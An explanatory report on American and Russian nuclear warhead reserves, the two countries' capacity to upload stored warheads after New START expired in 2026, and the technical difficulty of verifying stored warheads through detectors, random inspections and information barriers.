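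A country with a working warhead factory may still keep a large reserve. The Soviet Union seems to have kept most of its obsolete warheads intact, while the United States recycled its own. A Russian minister said the Soviet stockpile peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986, five years before the two countries signed START I. The Natural Resources Defense Council thought that about 33,000 of these might have been operational and the other 12,000 in reserve or retired. In 1996, the group estimated that Russia had about 12,000 warheads in reserve or waiting for dismantlement. It suspected that Russia might be planning a hedge of its own but noted that Russia had published no equivalent of the American review.

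### The totals since 1989 and the two arsenals now

The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads. The table gives the Department of Energy's totals for 30 September of each year since the fall of the Berlin Wall. They include active and inactive warheads but not retired ones.

| Years | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–1993 | 22,217 | 21,392 | 19,008 | 13,708 | 11,511 |
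| 1994–1998 | 10,979 | 10,904 | 11,011 | 10,903 | 10,732 |
| 1999–2003 | 10,685 | 10,577 | 10,526 | 10,457 | 10,027 |
| 2004–2008 | 8,570 | 8,360 | 7,853 | 5,709 | 5,273 |
| 2009–2013 | 5,113 | 5,066 | 4,897 | 4,881 | 4,804 |
| 2014–2018 | 4,717 | 4,571 | 4,018 | 3,822 | 3,785 |
| 2019–2023 | 3,805 | 3,750 | 3,713 | 3,768 | 3,748 |

Most of the decline came in two bursts, one under each President Bush, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency*. The total has occasionally risen. It went up by 20 in the year to September 2019, possibly because the United States had begun producing the W76-2, a low-yield version of a Trident missile warhead.

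These totals fall when the government retires a warhead, which can be years before anyone takes it apart. Between September 2003 and September 2007, the stockpile fell by 4,318 warheads, but the Department of Energy dismantled only 1,284. The rest were left waiting for dismantlement.

The United States has published no total for any year after 2023, and Russia does not publish its own. The next table therefore uses independent estimates for early 2026. The American estimates come from the study by Kristensen and colleagues, and the Russian ones come from *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026).

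| Warheads, early 2026 | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed on ICBMs | 400 | 892 |
| Deployed on submarine missiles | 970 | 704 |
| At bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| Nonstrategic, at air bases in Europe | 100 | 0 |
| **All deployed** | **1,770** | **1,796** |
| **In reserve** | **1,930** | **2,604** |
| **Military stockpile** | **3,700** | **4,400** |
| **Retired, awaiting dismantlement** | **1,342** | **1,020** |
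| **All intact warheads** | **5,042** | **5,420** |

The Russian reserve consists of about 810 strategic warheads and 1,794 nonstrategic ones. The nonstrategic figure is the least certain in the table. Most of Russia's shorter-range missiles and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so counting them does not show how many warheads Russia has for them.

Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate of Russia's total this year mainly because of new American information. In March, US Strategic Command said that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, 2,600 for strategic forces and up to 2,000 for shorter-range, nonstrategic ones. The US government had not published such a figure in more than 30 years. The higher estimate therefore does not mean that Russia built several hundred warheads in a year. In 2020, Strategic Command predicted a large increase in Russian nonstrategic weapons,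 but this has not happened so far.

The retired warheads will take years to dismantle. The United States dismantled 69 in 2023, compared with more than 1,000 a year in much of the 1990s, and at the 2023 rate it would need 19 years to clear its queue. That queue may be longer than the table shows, because the Department of Energy put it at approximately 2,000 in 2023, and dismantlement at recent rates would not explain a fall to 1,342. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles 50 to 200 warheads a year, so it would need between five and 20 years to clear its own queue. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* (2026) predicts that new warheads will soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than retired ones are dismantled.

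### Did counting only deployed warheads create the reserves?

Under START I, the United States got the same credit for taking a warhead off a missile and storing it as for destroying it. The treaty required the country to reduce its counted warheads from 10,563 in 1990 to 6,000 by December 2001. But while the two sides were carrying out the treaty, the whole US stockpile, which it did not limit, shrank by only 453 warheads, or about 4 percent, between September 1994 and September 2001.

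The share of the stockpile in storage also grew. In early 1996, the Natural Resources Defense Council counted about 10,000 operational American warheads, and the official stockpile a few months earlier was 10,904. That leaves roughly 900 in reserve, or 8 percent of the stockpile. By 2026 the reserve was 52 percent. The two estimates use different definitions of "operational" and "deployed", so the real change was probably smaller, but it was still large.

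The treaties may have discouraged the United States from cutting below their limits. Chiles's advisers argued in 1994 that unilateral cuts below the START limits would not encourage Russia to negotiate. Rumsfeld wrote in his foreword to the 2001 review (published by the Acronym Institute) that the strategic force had changed little beyond what START required. Planners appear to have treated the limit on deployed weapons as a target, and they had no similar target for stored ones.

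But the same official totals show two large reductions that this explanation can't account for. By September 1994, a few months before START I took effect, the stockpile was already about half its 1989 size. It fell by 5,300 warheads in the year to September 1992 alone. George H. W. Bush had announced in September 1991, without a treaty, that the United States would withdraw most of its shorter-range nuclear weapons, and the government has since retired more than 90 percent of them. START I did not cover the weapons he withdrew, so this is only indirect evidence about strategic warheads, but it shows that an administration could give up thousands of warheads it was legally free to store.

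The second reduction is stronger evidence that the absence of a penalty for storing warheads was not enough to produce a large reserve. The Moscow Treaty did not limit stored warheads, yet the United States cut its stockpile by 43 percent between 2003 and 2007.

The result under New START was similar but milder. The United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads when the treaty took effect in February 2011, so it had to remove 250 from its count to comply. Between September 2010 and September 2018, it cut its stockpile by 1,281 warheads.

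The planned size of the hedge supports the same conclusion. The Natural Resources Defense Council put it at about 2,400 warheads in 1996, when the United States intended to deploy 3,500 under START II. In 2002, when the limit on deployed warheads was to be 2,200, the planned hedge was again up to 2,400. If every warhead removed from a missile had gone into the reserve, the planned hedge would have grown by about 1,300. Instead, the administration planned to retire the difference.

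Russia is a partial comparison, since the same treaties applied to it. New START would not have counted its 1,794 nonstrategic warheads whether they were deployed or stored, so the decision to count only deployed strategic warheads could explain at most the 810 strategic warheads in storage. That is less than half the American reserve. Russia's ability to make new warheads probably accounts for some of the difference. It also had less money in the 1990s and 2000s to maintain missiles with room for extra warheads.

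The treaties gave both countries a reason to take warheads off missiles but no reason to destroy them afterwards, and left each country to decide how many it would own. Without such a reason, the United States kept its stockpile almost level for a decade, while it had no factory to replace the warheads it destroyed and its military was unsure about Russia. When an administration decided that the country needed fewer warheads, the total fell quickly under the same counting rules. A limit on stored warheads would probably have brought this second reduction forward and would have made it binding. But the United States might also have refused such a limit, or insisted on a higher one for deployed weapons.

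### Deeper cuts that are easier to reverse

That last possibility underlies the main argument for allowing reserves. Military planners worry that a type of warhead will fail or a rival will become more dangerous. If they have to insure against both with deployed weapons, they will resist a low limit. A reserve lets them accept the limit because they know they could reverse it. This bargain was explicit in the 1994 review, and the Senate later approved the Moscow Treaty, which left the reserve untouched, with no votes against.

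Reducing the number of deployed warheads is useful even if the removed warheads still exist, because a warhead in a depot cannot be launched by mistake or used in a surprise attack. In the invented arsenal, a country with 100 warheads on missiles and 300 in storage is less dangerous on any given day than one with all 400 on missiles.

The reply is that the other side has to plan for the 400. Russian officials made this objection to the Moscow Treaty in 2002, when they asked for "irreversible" cuts. A reserve can also give the other side a reason to keep its own. Chiles's advisers wanted enough forces to match Russia's, so every warhead Russia stored was a reason for the United States to store one too. Neither side could remove the other's reason by cutting only its deployed force.

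Stored warheads also carry a risk of theft. In the same document that set out the hedge, the Department of Defense called the possible loss or theft of nondeployed warheads "a real risk to U.S. security" and saw merit in working with Russia to reduce it.

The argument for a reserve is strongest for the technical hedge, which lets a country stay within a low limit when a weapon fails. It is much weaker for the geopolitical hedge, because those warheads have no use unless the limit ends. A factory could serve part of that purpose and alarm the other side less. By Gordon's 2002 figures, a country that relied on new designs would have needed about five years to produce its first extra warhead, and a rival might well have noticed the work in that time. The responsive force, by contrast, was supposed to start returning warheads to service within weeks.

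## What could be redeployed after New START expired in February 2026

Since 5 February 2026, no treaty has limited how many stored warheads the United States and Russia can put back on their missiles and bombers. According to independent estimates, the United States has enough stored warheads to roughly double its deployed strategic force, while Russia could enlarge its own by a little under half. Loading bombers would take days, but loading submarines would take months and some land-based missiles would take years. By early December 2026, neither country had visibly started adding warheads, and they had not begun talks on new limits.

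### What each force could add

The table's estimates of deployed weapons come from Kristensen and colleagues, who count weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed. Most of its estimates of possible additions come from the Federation of American Scientists, where the same researchers work.

| Force | Deployed, early 2026 | Possible addition | Time needed | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | 400 | Up to 400 | Several years for the empty silos | Parts and crews |
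| US submarines | 970 | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically | Many months | Port visits and targeting flexibility |
| US bombers | 300 | Up to 500 | Days or weeks for weapons already at the bases | Risk of accidents and attacks |
| Russian land-based missiles | 892 | About 400 | Several years | Work on each missile |
| Russian submarines | 704 | 200–300 | Months | Targeting flexibility |
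| Russian bombers | 200 | Uncertain | Hours or days | Supply of stored weapons |

### American missiles in silos

Each of the 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles carries a single W87 or W78 warhead. According to Kristensen and colleagues, only the missiles equipped for the W78 could carry two or three. If those are half the force, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests, 200 missiles with three warheads and 200 with one would carry 800 in all. That is also the number of warheads that Kristensen and colleagues think the Air Force has for these missiles. (The Federation's article names a re-entry vehicle called the Mk21A as the one that makes this possible. This looks like a slip, because the Air Force is still developing the Mk21A for a future missile and expects the first deliveries in fiscal year 2032.)

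The United States also has the 50 empty silos that it kept usable under New START. Putting missiles in them would probably take several years, and it would not raise the maximum number of deployed warheads if the Air Force has only 800 for all its missiles.

Parts are one obstacle. At least some of the deployed missiles would need a new bus before they could carry three warheads, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* (2026). The negotiators of START I wanted this kind of delay when they required new platforms for downloaded missiles. The Air Force has kept up the skill by occasionally testing a Minuteman III with several unarmed re-entry vehicles, and in July 2020 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota practised returning one missile to three warheads. Converting 200 missiles in silos spread over several states would be a much larger task.

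The Air Force is also short of people and money for the job, because it is preparing to replace the Minuteman III with a new missile, the Sentinel. That programme is several years late, and in 2024 the Pentagon put its cost at $141 billion. The Air Force first planned to refurbish the old silos but now has to rebuild them.

The Sentinel's delay could lead to an upload. In 2020 the Air Force calculated that a three-year delay might leave about 85 fewer missiles on alert, and Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon might respond by adding warheads to the rest. Two extra warheads on each of 43 missiles would make up the loss and keep the deployed total at about 400, but Russian analysts who learned of the loading might reasonably see it as the start of an expansion.

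### American submarines

The United States could add the most warheads on its submarines. With two of the 14 in overhaul, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* assumes, the other 12 have 240 missiles, which carry four or five warheads each on average and could carry eight. A full load would be 1,920 warheads, or 950 more than now, slightly above the Federation's theoretical estimate of 800 to 900. (TWZ gives a maximum of 14 for some types of warhead. Loading 14 on every missile would take about 2,400 more warheads, and the whole American reserve is about 1,930.)

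The Federation considers an increase of 400 to 500 more realistic because military planners want a choice of how many warheads to fire. Firing a missile uses all its warheads, so a submarine with eight on every missile could not carry out a strike with fewer than eight. Adding 400 to 500 warheads would bring the average to about six per missile, so some missiles could still carry only one or two.

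Crews can load warheads only in port. The submarines return on a rotating schedule, so loading the whole fleet would take many months.

The Navy could also reopen the 56 missile tubes, four on each submarine, that it disabled to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for this work, about $1.1 million per tube, which is to begin after 1 March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months or even years and to meet strong opposition within the government. Reopened tubes on 12 operational submarines could hold 48 more missiles, which would carry about 190 warheads at four per missile or 380 at eight.

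The extra tubes would not last, because the Navy is replacing these submarines with 12 Columbia-class submarines, which have only 16 tubes each. Howard (2026), a Navy officer writing in *Proceedings*, calculates in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that this will cut the number of tubes by 43 percent, from 336 to 192. The 336 includes the 56 disabled tubes, and measured from the 280 that now work, the cut is 31 percent. The United States could compensate by putting more warheads on each remaining missile, but planners would lose some flexibility.

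### American bombers

American bombers have not stood on alert with nuclear weapons since 1992. Hundreds of their weapons are stored at bomber bases, where crews could load them within days or weeks, and the Air Force could bring more from central depots. The Federation estimates that up to 800 are available. Kristensen and colleagues already count 300 of these as deployed, so by their figures the bombers could add at most 500.

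The supply of weapons seems to limit the bomber force more than the number of aircraft does. The 66 nuclear bombers that the United States declared in 2021 could carry more than 1,000 weapons at 16 each, but the Air Force has only about 800 for them. The Air Force might also restore nuclear equipment to the dozens of B-52s that it converted to conventional weapons under New START, which a law signed in December 2024 allows but does not require. Russian officials had complained that the conversion would be easy to reverse, since it consisted largely of removing a switch and a connection box and capping some wires. Restoring the B-52s would let the Air Force spread its weapons over more aircraft but would not increase the number of weapons.

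Loading bombers is the fastest way to enlarge the deployed force, but the Federation warns that live weapons on aircraft are much more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks than weapons in bunkers. A government might accept that risk for a few weeks in a crisis, but it has less reason to do so for years, since weapons in a bunker beside the runway can be ready for use within days.

### Russia's smaller reserve of strategic warheads

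Russia also removed warheads from several types of missile to meet New START's limits. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could put about 400 back on its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 on its submarines, perhaps more in future. Russian planners have the same reason as American ones to avoid filling every submarine missile. Kristensen and colleagues expect that arming the bombers would take hours or days, fully uploading the submarines would take months, and changing every land-based missile would take several years.

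They also write that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent, citing a 2023 study. This is hard to reconcile with their current estimates. Deploying all 810 stored strategic warheads would increase the deployed arsenal by 45 percent, and a 60 percent increase would take nearly 1,100. Russia could close the gap by making new warheads or repairing retired ones.

The same figures leave few extra weapons for Russia's bombers. If 600 to 700 of the 810 stored warheads went onto missiles, only 110 to 210 would remain, and some of those might not fit bomber weapons. Most of the "hundreds" that the Federation says Russian bombers could carry are probably the 200 already at their bases.

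Knox's report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?* (2026), finds that both countries could double their deployed forces. This fits the estimates above for the United States but seems too high for Russia. Russia has more warheads in reserve than the United States, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) points out, but most of them are nonstrategic warheads, which Russia cannot put on long-range missiles.

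### Where the figure of 3,500 comes from

Pavel Podvig (2026), in *Life after New START*, writes that the United States could go from New START's 1,550 deployed warheads to about 3,500. Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, refers readers to the Federation's work, and its maximums come to nearly the same total:

- 800 on land-based missiles;
- 1,770 to 1,870 on submarines;
- 800 for bombers.

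These add up to between 3,370 and 3,470, which differs from Podvig's 3,500 only because of rounding. But his two figures follow different counting rules. New START's 1,550 counted each bomber as one warhead, while 3,500 includes every weapon the bombers could use. Kristensen and colleagues count 1,670 American strategic warheads as deployed today, including the 300 at bomber bases, so the real increase would be 1,700 to 1,800 warheads, not the 1,950 that Podvig's figures imply. The Council on Foreign Relations reports an estimate of 1,900 within a decade.

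An upload on this scale would use almost all of the 1,930 warheads in reserve, leaving the United States with only 130 to 230 to replace any that failed. A defect in one major type of warhead could disable several hundred at once. The retirements planned before 2030 would also lower the maximum. The figure of 3,500 is useful as an upper limit on what Russia has to consider. But no administration is likely to want a force that large, and the Federation calls a maximum upload by either country highly unlikely.

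### Suspension and the American finding for 2024

The two countries had stopped checking each other's warheads well before the treaty ended. They paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data. According to *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026), Putin's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that France and the United Kingdom join arms control talks. He later said that Russia would still keep to the treaty's main limits. The United States pointed out that the treaty had no provision for suspension, then withheld its own data in response.

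Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The last US declaration, for 1 March 2023, listed 1,419.

In January 2025, the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. It also said with high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the limits. With only one warhead to spare, Russia could have gone slightly over the limit by returning a single missile with several warheads to its silo after maintenance before taking another out.

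The Federation notes that the United States reached this finding with national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors). These were apparently good enough to rule out a large Russian upload, but not to determine whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit. Only a large upload would matter to the military balance, but even a small excess violates a treaty with an exact limit, and a disputed violation can do political damage.

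### Putin's offer and the end of the treaty

On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections or exchanges of data. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "If it expires, it expires." His government had not formally replied by 4 February, the day before the treaty ended.

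On the treaty's last day, Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed keeping its limits informally for six months while they negotiated. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, writes that a Kremlin spokesman confirmed the discussions but American officials did not. Trump then called New START a "badly negotiated deal" and said he wanted a new treaty. The two countries did agree that day to resume high-level military contacts, which they had suspended in 2021.

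On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president ordered it. He did not announce an upload, but his statement publicly confirmed that the stored warheads could be used to expand the force as well as to insure against defects. He also complained that New START had left out Russia's shorter-range weapons.

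Five days later, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States had made no such promise, and another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that Washington had rejected Putin's offer.

### No visible upload by December 2026

Neither country appears to have deployed more weapons since the treaty expired. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, a report for the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) found no sign by late September of extra deployed warheads or launchers on either side. American officials had denied that there was an informal agreement to keep the limits. In October, Howard described 20 tubes on each American submarine as operational, which suggests that the Navy had not yet reopened any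 of the other four.

This evidence is better for launchers than for warheads. Without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders could miss a few dozen extra warheads on either side. Before the treaty expired, Podvig thought the United States might upload openly, reporting roughly how many warheads it had returned, or might leave others uncertain.

He also described a third scenario, in which Washington would declare itself free of obligations but neither upload warheads nor promise to stay within the limits. He thought this unlikely because, in his view, nearly all American experts favored a larger force. On the public evidence, this scenario is the closest of his to what happened in the first ten months.

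The two governments spent much of that time blaming each other. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told the Russian state news service Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026) that the treaty had lapsed because Washington had declared itself ready to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", by which he apparently meant its capacity to upload. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that the two countries were not in dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. By late September, the Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday".

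Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the statement did not set ambitious goals.

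Trump's remarks that morning suggest the sides were far apart. He told Fox News that when he asked China to stop its build-up, China asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, and he called that "a hard thing". That number is close to the size of the American reserve, although Trump did not say which weapons he meant. Xi's statement before the meeting left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The omission could be a small opening for talks, but China had not said it had dropped the demand.

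Russia's offer covers only the year to 5 February 2027. Putin has said he will then consider whether to continue.

### The case for adding warheads

The main American argument for an upload is that China's nuclear arsenal is growing. When the United States negotiated New START, Russia was its only nuclear rival of similar size. China now has more than 600 warheads, and the US government expects it to have 1,000 by 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that this growth gives the United States more targets to cover, and he recommended a "modest" upload.

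Admiral Charles Richard, a former head of Strategic Command, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February that he thought staying within New START's limits would keep the United States from responding to China. Breaking Defense's *New START expires* (2026) reports his worry that Russia and China might attack together, or that one might take advantage of a U.S. war with the other. A bipartisan commission took a similar view in its 2023 report and called for plans to add warheads to land-based missiles, make B-52s nuclear-capable again and reopen the disabled submarine launch tubes. Congress has since required annual briefings on the commission's recommendations, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*.

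A modest upload would not necessarily have exceeded the old limits. The United States declared 1,419 warheads in 2023, 131 below the limit of 1,550. If its forces have changed little since, it could add about 130 warheads on submarines to cover Chinese targets and still meet Lavrov's condition. Richard's objection therefore applies only to larger increases. But Russia could not confirm how many warheads the United States had added, because neither side now declares its numbers.

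The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute that favours stronger nuclear forces, objects to keeping the limits without verification, arguing that Russia could cheat at little risk while the United States obeyed. The finding for 2024 partly supports this, since Russia may have exceeded the limit and faced no obvious consequences. But according to the same finding, American intelligence would probably have noticed a large upload, and the United States could then have begun its own. Podvig suggested answering Putin's offer with a request for data exchanges and notifications. These do not need a formal treaty, whereas inspections do, largely because inspectors need legal immunity. He expected Russia to refuse but thought it worth asking.

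### The case against

Opponents of an upload doubt that it would leave the United States better off. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asked the Council on Foreign Relations why anyone would expect Russia and China not to respond with increases of their own, which would return the United States to its original problem. Long's argument also depends on China not responding, because more Chinese missiles would mean more targets to cover. But China is already expanding its arsenal without an American upload, so forgoing one would not guarantee Chinese restraint.

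Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, urged senators to accept Putin's offer for a year. She argued that Russia can move warheads out of storage "very rapidly" and might end up "sprinting away from us". A year's delay, she argued, would let the United States prepare for China without also facing a Russian upload.

The Federation's estimates only partly support Gottemoeller. Russia has fewer than half as many strategic warheads to add as the United States, and adding them to its land-based missiles could take years. Any Russian advantage would have to come from speed in the early months or from its working warhead factories, and the published estimates do not show that Russia would be faster on submarines or bombers. Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, noted that the war in Ukraine has also strained Russia's resources. Gottemoeller's argument for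 delay is still reasonable without a Russian sprint, because the United States was not ready to upload quickly and would have given up little by waiting a year.

That lack of readiness is another reason for caution. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START talks, said the Pentagon would not want an upload to compete with the replacement of its missiles, submarines and bombers. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034, and most of the new programmes are late. Uploading the Minuteman III would require some of the same crews and money as its replacement, the Sentinel.

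The warheads are ageing too. Tim Morrison, who worked on national security in Trump's first administration, told the senators that by 2035 every American nuclear weapon will be past its intended life, by 30 years on average. He was warning that deterrence is weakening, but ageing is also a reason to keep a good number of spare warheads in storage, and a large upload would use them up.

Elliott added that uncertainty alone can push weapon numbers up, even if neither country has moved a warhead. Without inspections, intelligence agencies will give wider ranges for the size of Russia's force, and commanders who plan for the top of the range will "probably ask for more stuff".

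In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, proposed that the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing strategic missiles and bombers. The promise would directly address uploading while leaving the stored warheads where they are. Without inspections, though, each government would largely have to trust what the others said about their warheads.

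## Why stored warheads stayed outside the counts

No strategic arms treaty counted stored warheads, partly because they are hard to count and partly because governments did not want them counted. A warhead is small, and satellites cannot see it inside a bunker. Inspectors can check every site on a list without learning whether the list is complete. Radiation measurements that could confirm an object is a warhead can also reveal its design. The United States also wanted to keep a reserve, and neither Washington nor Moscow wanted foreigners in its storage sites. Since the 1960s, scientists have made good progress on confirming warheads without revealing their design, but much less on finding undeclared sites.

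### Why warheads on missiles are easier to count

Inspectors counting deployed warheads know where to look. Satellites can find silos and submarines, and each missile has room for only a few warheads. An American official quoted in Future Policy's *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015) said New START gave the United States its first data on how many warheads Russia's missiles were carrying.

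New START's inspectors counted covered re-entry vehicles and did not have to prove that any were nuclear. They used radiation detectors only on objects that the owner said were non-nuclear, so the readings revealed no weapon secrets.

Warheads in a storage bunker are hard to count because the bunker has no fixed number of places for them, some of its containers may hold spare parts or training dummies, and trucks can empty it overnight.

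### How close a detector has to be

In the late 1980s, Soviet scientists disagreed about how far away a detector could find a warhead. One institute director claimed it could do so from kilometres away. A joint group of American and Soviet scientists estimated tens of metres, and less if the owner added shielding.

On 5 July 1989, scientists tried seven detection methods on a nuclear-armed missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava, off Yalta. The Soviet Navy had left one such missile in the ship's 16 launch tubes. The US and Soviet governments were then arguing over nuclear cruise missiles on ships, and Washington said nobody could verify a limit on them. According to Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, the Soviet government arranged the demonstration with the Natural Resources Defense Council to break this impasse.

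The American team put a germanium gamma-ray detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Their hosts allowed ten minutes of recording, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. Cochran (2011), who led the team, admits in *The Black Sea Experiment* that they stretched this to about 24 minutes by adding "calibration" periods. The readings clearly showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible.

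A Soviet helicopter with large neutron detectors detected the warhead from as far as 76 metres away, where the detectors registered about one neutron per second. Two other Soviet systems failed. One, on a ship passing alongside, could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from the natural radioactivity of the Slava's steel, and the other was on shore, too far away to detect the warhead.

The conditions were also unusually easy, because the launcher was unshielded and in the open above the deck. Both teams agreed afterwards that shielding or a nearby reactor could make a warhead almost impossible to detect. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, 2010) notes that the helicopter system also could not identify the type of warhead.

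Inspectors can therefore use radiation detectors to check a place they already suspect, but not to search a whole country. A circle with a radius of 76 metres covers less than 0.02 square kilometres, while Russia covers about 17 million. Satellites can search that much land but cannot tell a truck carrying nuclear warheads from one carrying conventional ones.

### Random inspections and undeclared sites

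Since nobody can search everywhere, a treaty on stored warheads would have to begin with each country declaring what it has and where. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the declared sites.

Suppose a country declares N sites, that f of those declarations are false, and that inspectors check n sites. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration is

1 − C(N − f, n) / C(N, n),

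where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every site they choose is an honest one. If only one declaration is false, the formula reduces to n/N.

The first section's invented arsenal includes 300 stored warheads. Its owner could declare only 250, five in each of 50 bunkers, and hide the other 50 by putting ten extra in each of five bunkers. Inspectors who check ten bunkers would have a 69 percent chance of choosing at least one of those five. Checking 22 would raise the chance to 95 percent.

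Now suppose the owner puts the 50 extra warheads in a building that it has not declared. All 50 declarations are true, so the inspectors would find nothing wrong even if they visited every bunker. The formula gives the chance of catching a lie about a declared site and says nothing about the rest of the country. (Draft AI agreements have the same difficulty with chips in undeclared buildings.)

Baker describes how this weakness affected the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspections originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a nuclear weapon despite being inspected. Governments then strengthened the system, and inspectors now also follow up tips from national intelligence agencies about suspect sites. Such tips would probably help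 less with stored warheads, because a secret weapons programme needs factories and supplies that intelligence agencies may notice, while a finished warhead can sit in an ordinary-looking building for years.

Small stockpiles also require more thorough checking. Experts in the Trilateral Initiative, a 1990s project, assumed that a diversion of about one percent of a monitored stock could matter strategically. If one percent of the items in a stock of 10,000 are false, inspectors need to check fewer than 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. In a stock of 300 with the same share of false items, they need to check 189. Jerome Wiesner, an adviser to President Kennedy, argued in 1961 that disarmament would need stricter verification as arsenals approached zero, because a small hidden stock would then matter more.

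### How much inspectors have to see

In 1967, the United States tested whether inspectors could recognise a real warhead without learning its secrets. In an exercise called Field Test 34, military officers played Soviet inspectors at four American weapons plants. The plants presented 72 objects for destruction, 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. The inspectors had four levels of access, and the table gives the results that Cliff and colleagues report.

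| What inspectors could do | Correct judgements | Secrets exposed while inspecting the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Examine, measure and weigh the outside | 48% | 2 |
| Also look through open access doors and use Geiger counters | 68% | 4 |
| Also take photographs and identify radioactive materials | 75% | 6 |
| Also study X-rays | 80% | 58 |

The teams with the least access were right less often than an inspector who called every object real, who would have been right 56 percent of the time. X-rays added only five percentage points of accuracy and exposed 52 more classified details. The whole exercise, including tours of the plants, exposed 34 classified details at the lowest level of access and 112 at the highest. The organisers had not tried to hide them. They thought a purpose-built plant could protect almost all of them, but that inspectors there would have very little confidence in what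 they saw.

The inspectors did even worse when they checked the uranium and plutonium from the dismantled weapons. Plant staff falsified 187 measurements by altering samples or instruments. The inspectors caught seven, mostly because equipment had malfunctioned or staff had made mistakes. The organisers concluded that inspectors needed complete control of their instruments, preferably in their own laboratories.

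If a treaty only limits how many warheads a country may have, inspectors do not need to prove that each one is real. A country gains nothing by passing off a fake as a warhead, because the fake counts toward its limit. Inspectors could count every sealed container as one warhead unless the owner showed that it held no nuclear material. Proof becomes important when a treaty requires countries to destroy warheads, because a country could hide 100 real warheads, declare 100 fakes in their place, and get credit for destroying the fakes.

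### Tags, seals and pass-or-fail tests

The simplest tools keep track of a container without revealing what is inside. An inspector attaches a tag with a unique mark, closes the lid with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and photographs both. On the next visit, the inspector compares the seal with the photograph. Cameras and checks at the doors cover the time between visits.

This record, called a chain of custody, shows that the container is the same one and that nobody has opened it, but not that it ever held a warhead. Still, if every declared warhead had a tag, a single untagged one would prove a violation, much as a missile without a declared serial number would have under START I.

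To check the contents, inspectors can test for a few agreed properties, or attributes. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such a test in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Its purpose was to let the IAEA monitor plutonium from weapons programmes so that neither country could use it in weapons again. The experts reviewed the IAEA's usual measurements and found that all of them could reveal secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three attributes:

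- the object contains plutonium;
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is 0.1 or less, as in weapons-grade material;
- the plutonium weighs more than an agreed minimum.

A gamma-ray detector checks the first two, and a neutron counter helps measure the weight. The readings go to an information barrier, a device that compares them with the agreed values and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail". The experts built and demonstrated a prototype.

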